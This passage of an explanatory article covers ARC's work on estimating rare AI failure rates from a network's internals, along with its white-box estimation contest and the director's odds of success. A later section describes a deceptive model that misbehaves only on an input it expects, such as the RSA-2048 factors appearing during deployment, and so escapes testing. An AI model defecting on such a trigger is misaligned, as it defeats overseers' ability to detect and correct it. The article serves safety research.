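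This is better evidence for ARC's approach than the language-model experiments, where searching for inputs did better. But the weights were random, and a random network has no goal. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithms would drop them. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The remaining step, which it expects to be much harder, is to keep the estimate accurate after each training update.

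If it worked, developers could train M directly on the calculated loss, and a dangerous event that never occurred in any sample would still affect the gradient. The researchers have demonstrated this only by training one small network to imitate a random network of a different width, and the method did not outperform ordinary training. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

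In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates a 10% or so chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems that surpass people at nearly everything make the work obsolete. The plan requires every regularity in a computation to have an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also requires that the explanation not be much harder to find than the regularity was, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. If the plan fails, there is a good chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

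### An input that only the model expects

Even if ARC solved all of these problems and could calculate M's failure rate exactly on any distribution, the answer would still depend on D. ARC concedes that a deceptive M might know it will encounter a particular input that gives it a good opportunity, and that an adversary who does not know of that input, or cannot produce it, will not detect the danger.

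Making D broader helps only a little. If developers added enough noise to turn the training queries into completely random text, D would include every possible input. The factors of RSA-2048 would be among them, but with a probability far below 10⁻³⁰⁰. For a model that always misbehaves when it receives the factors, an exact calculation would return a number of about that size, even though the chance that somebody publishes them during M's deployment might be 0.3. The estimate would therefore be almost useless for judging the real risk, although ARC thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

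ARC's examples of such inputs are the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve, and a future state of the world that it has predicted from obscure principles of sociology. A developer who knew of the prediction could write a D that gives the situation a realistic probability. ARC therefore wants the estimate to include all of M's information about its future inputs, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. M may have a forecast of its queries in five years that does not appear in its answers, and the developers would have to read that forecast from its internals before they could calculate how M would respond to those queries.
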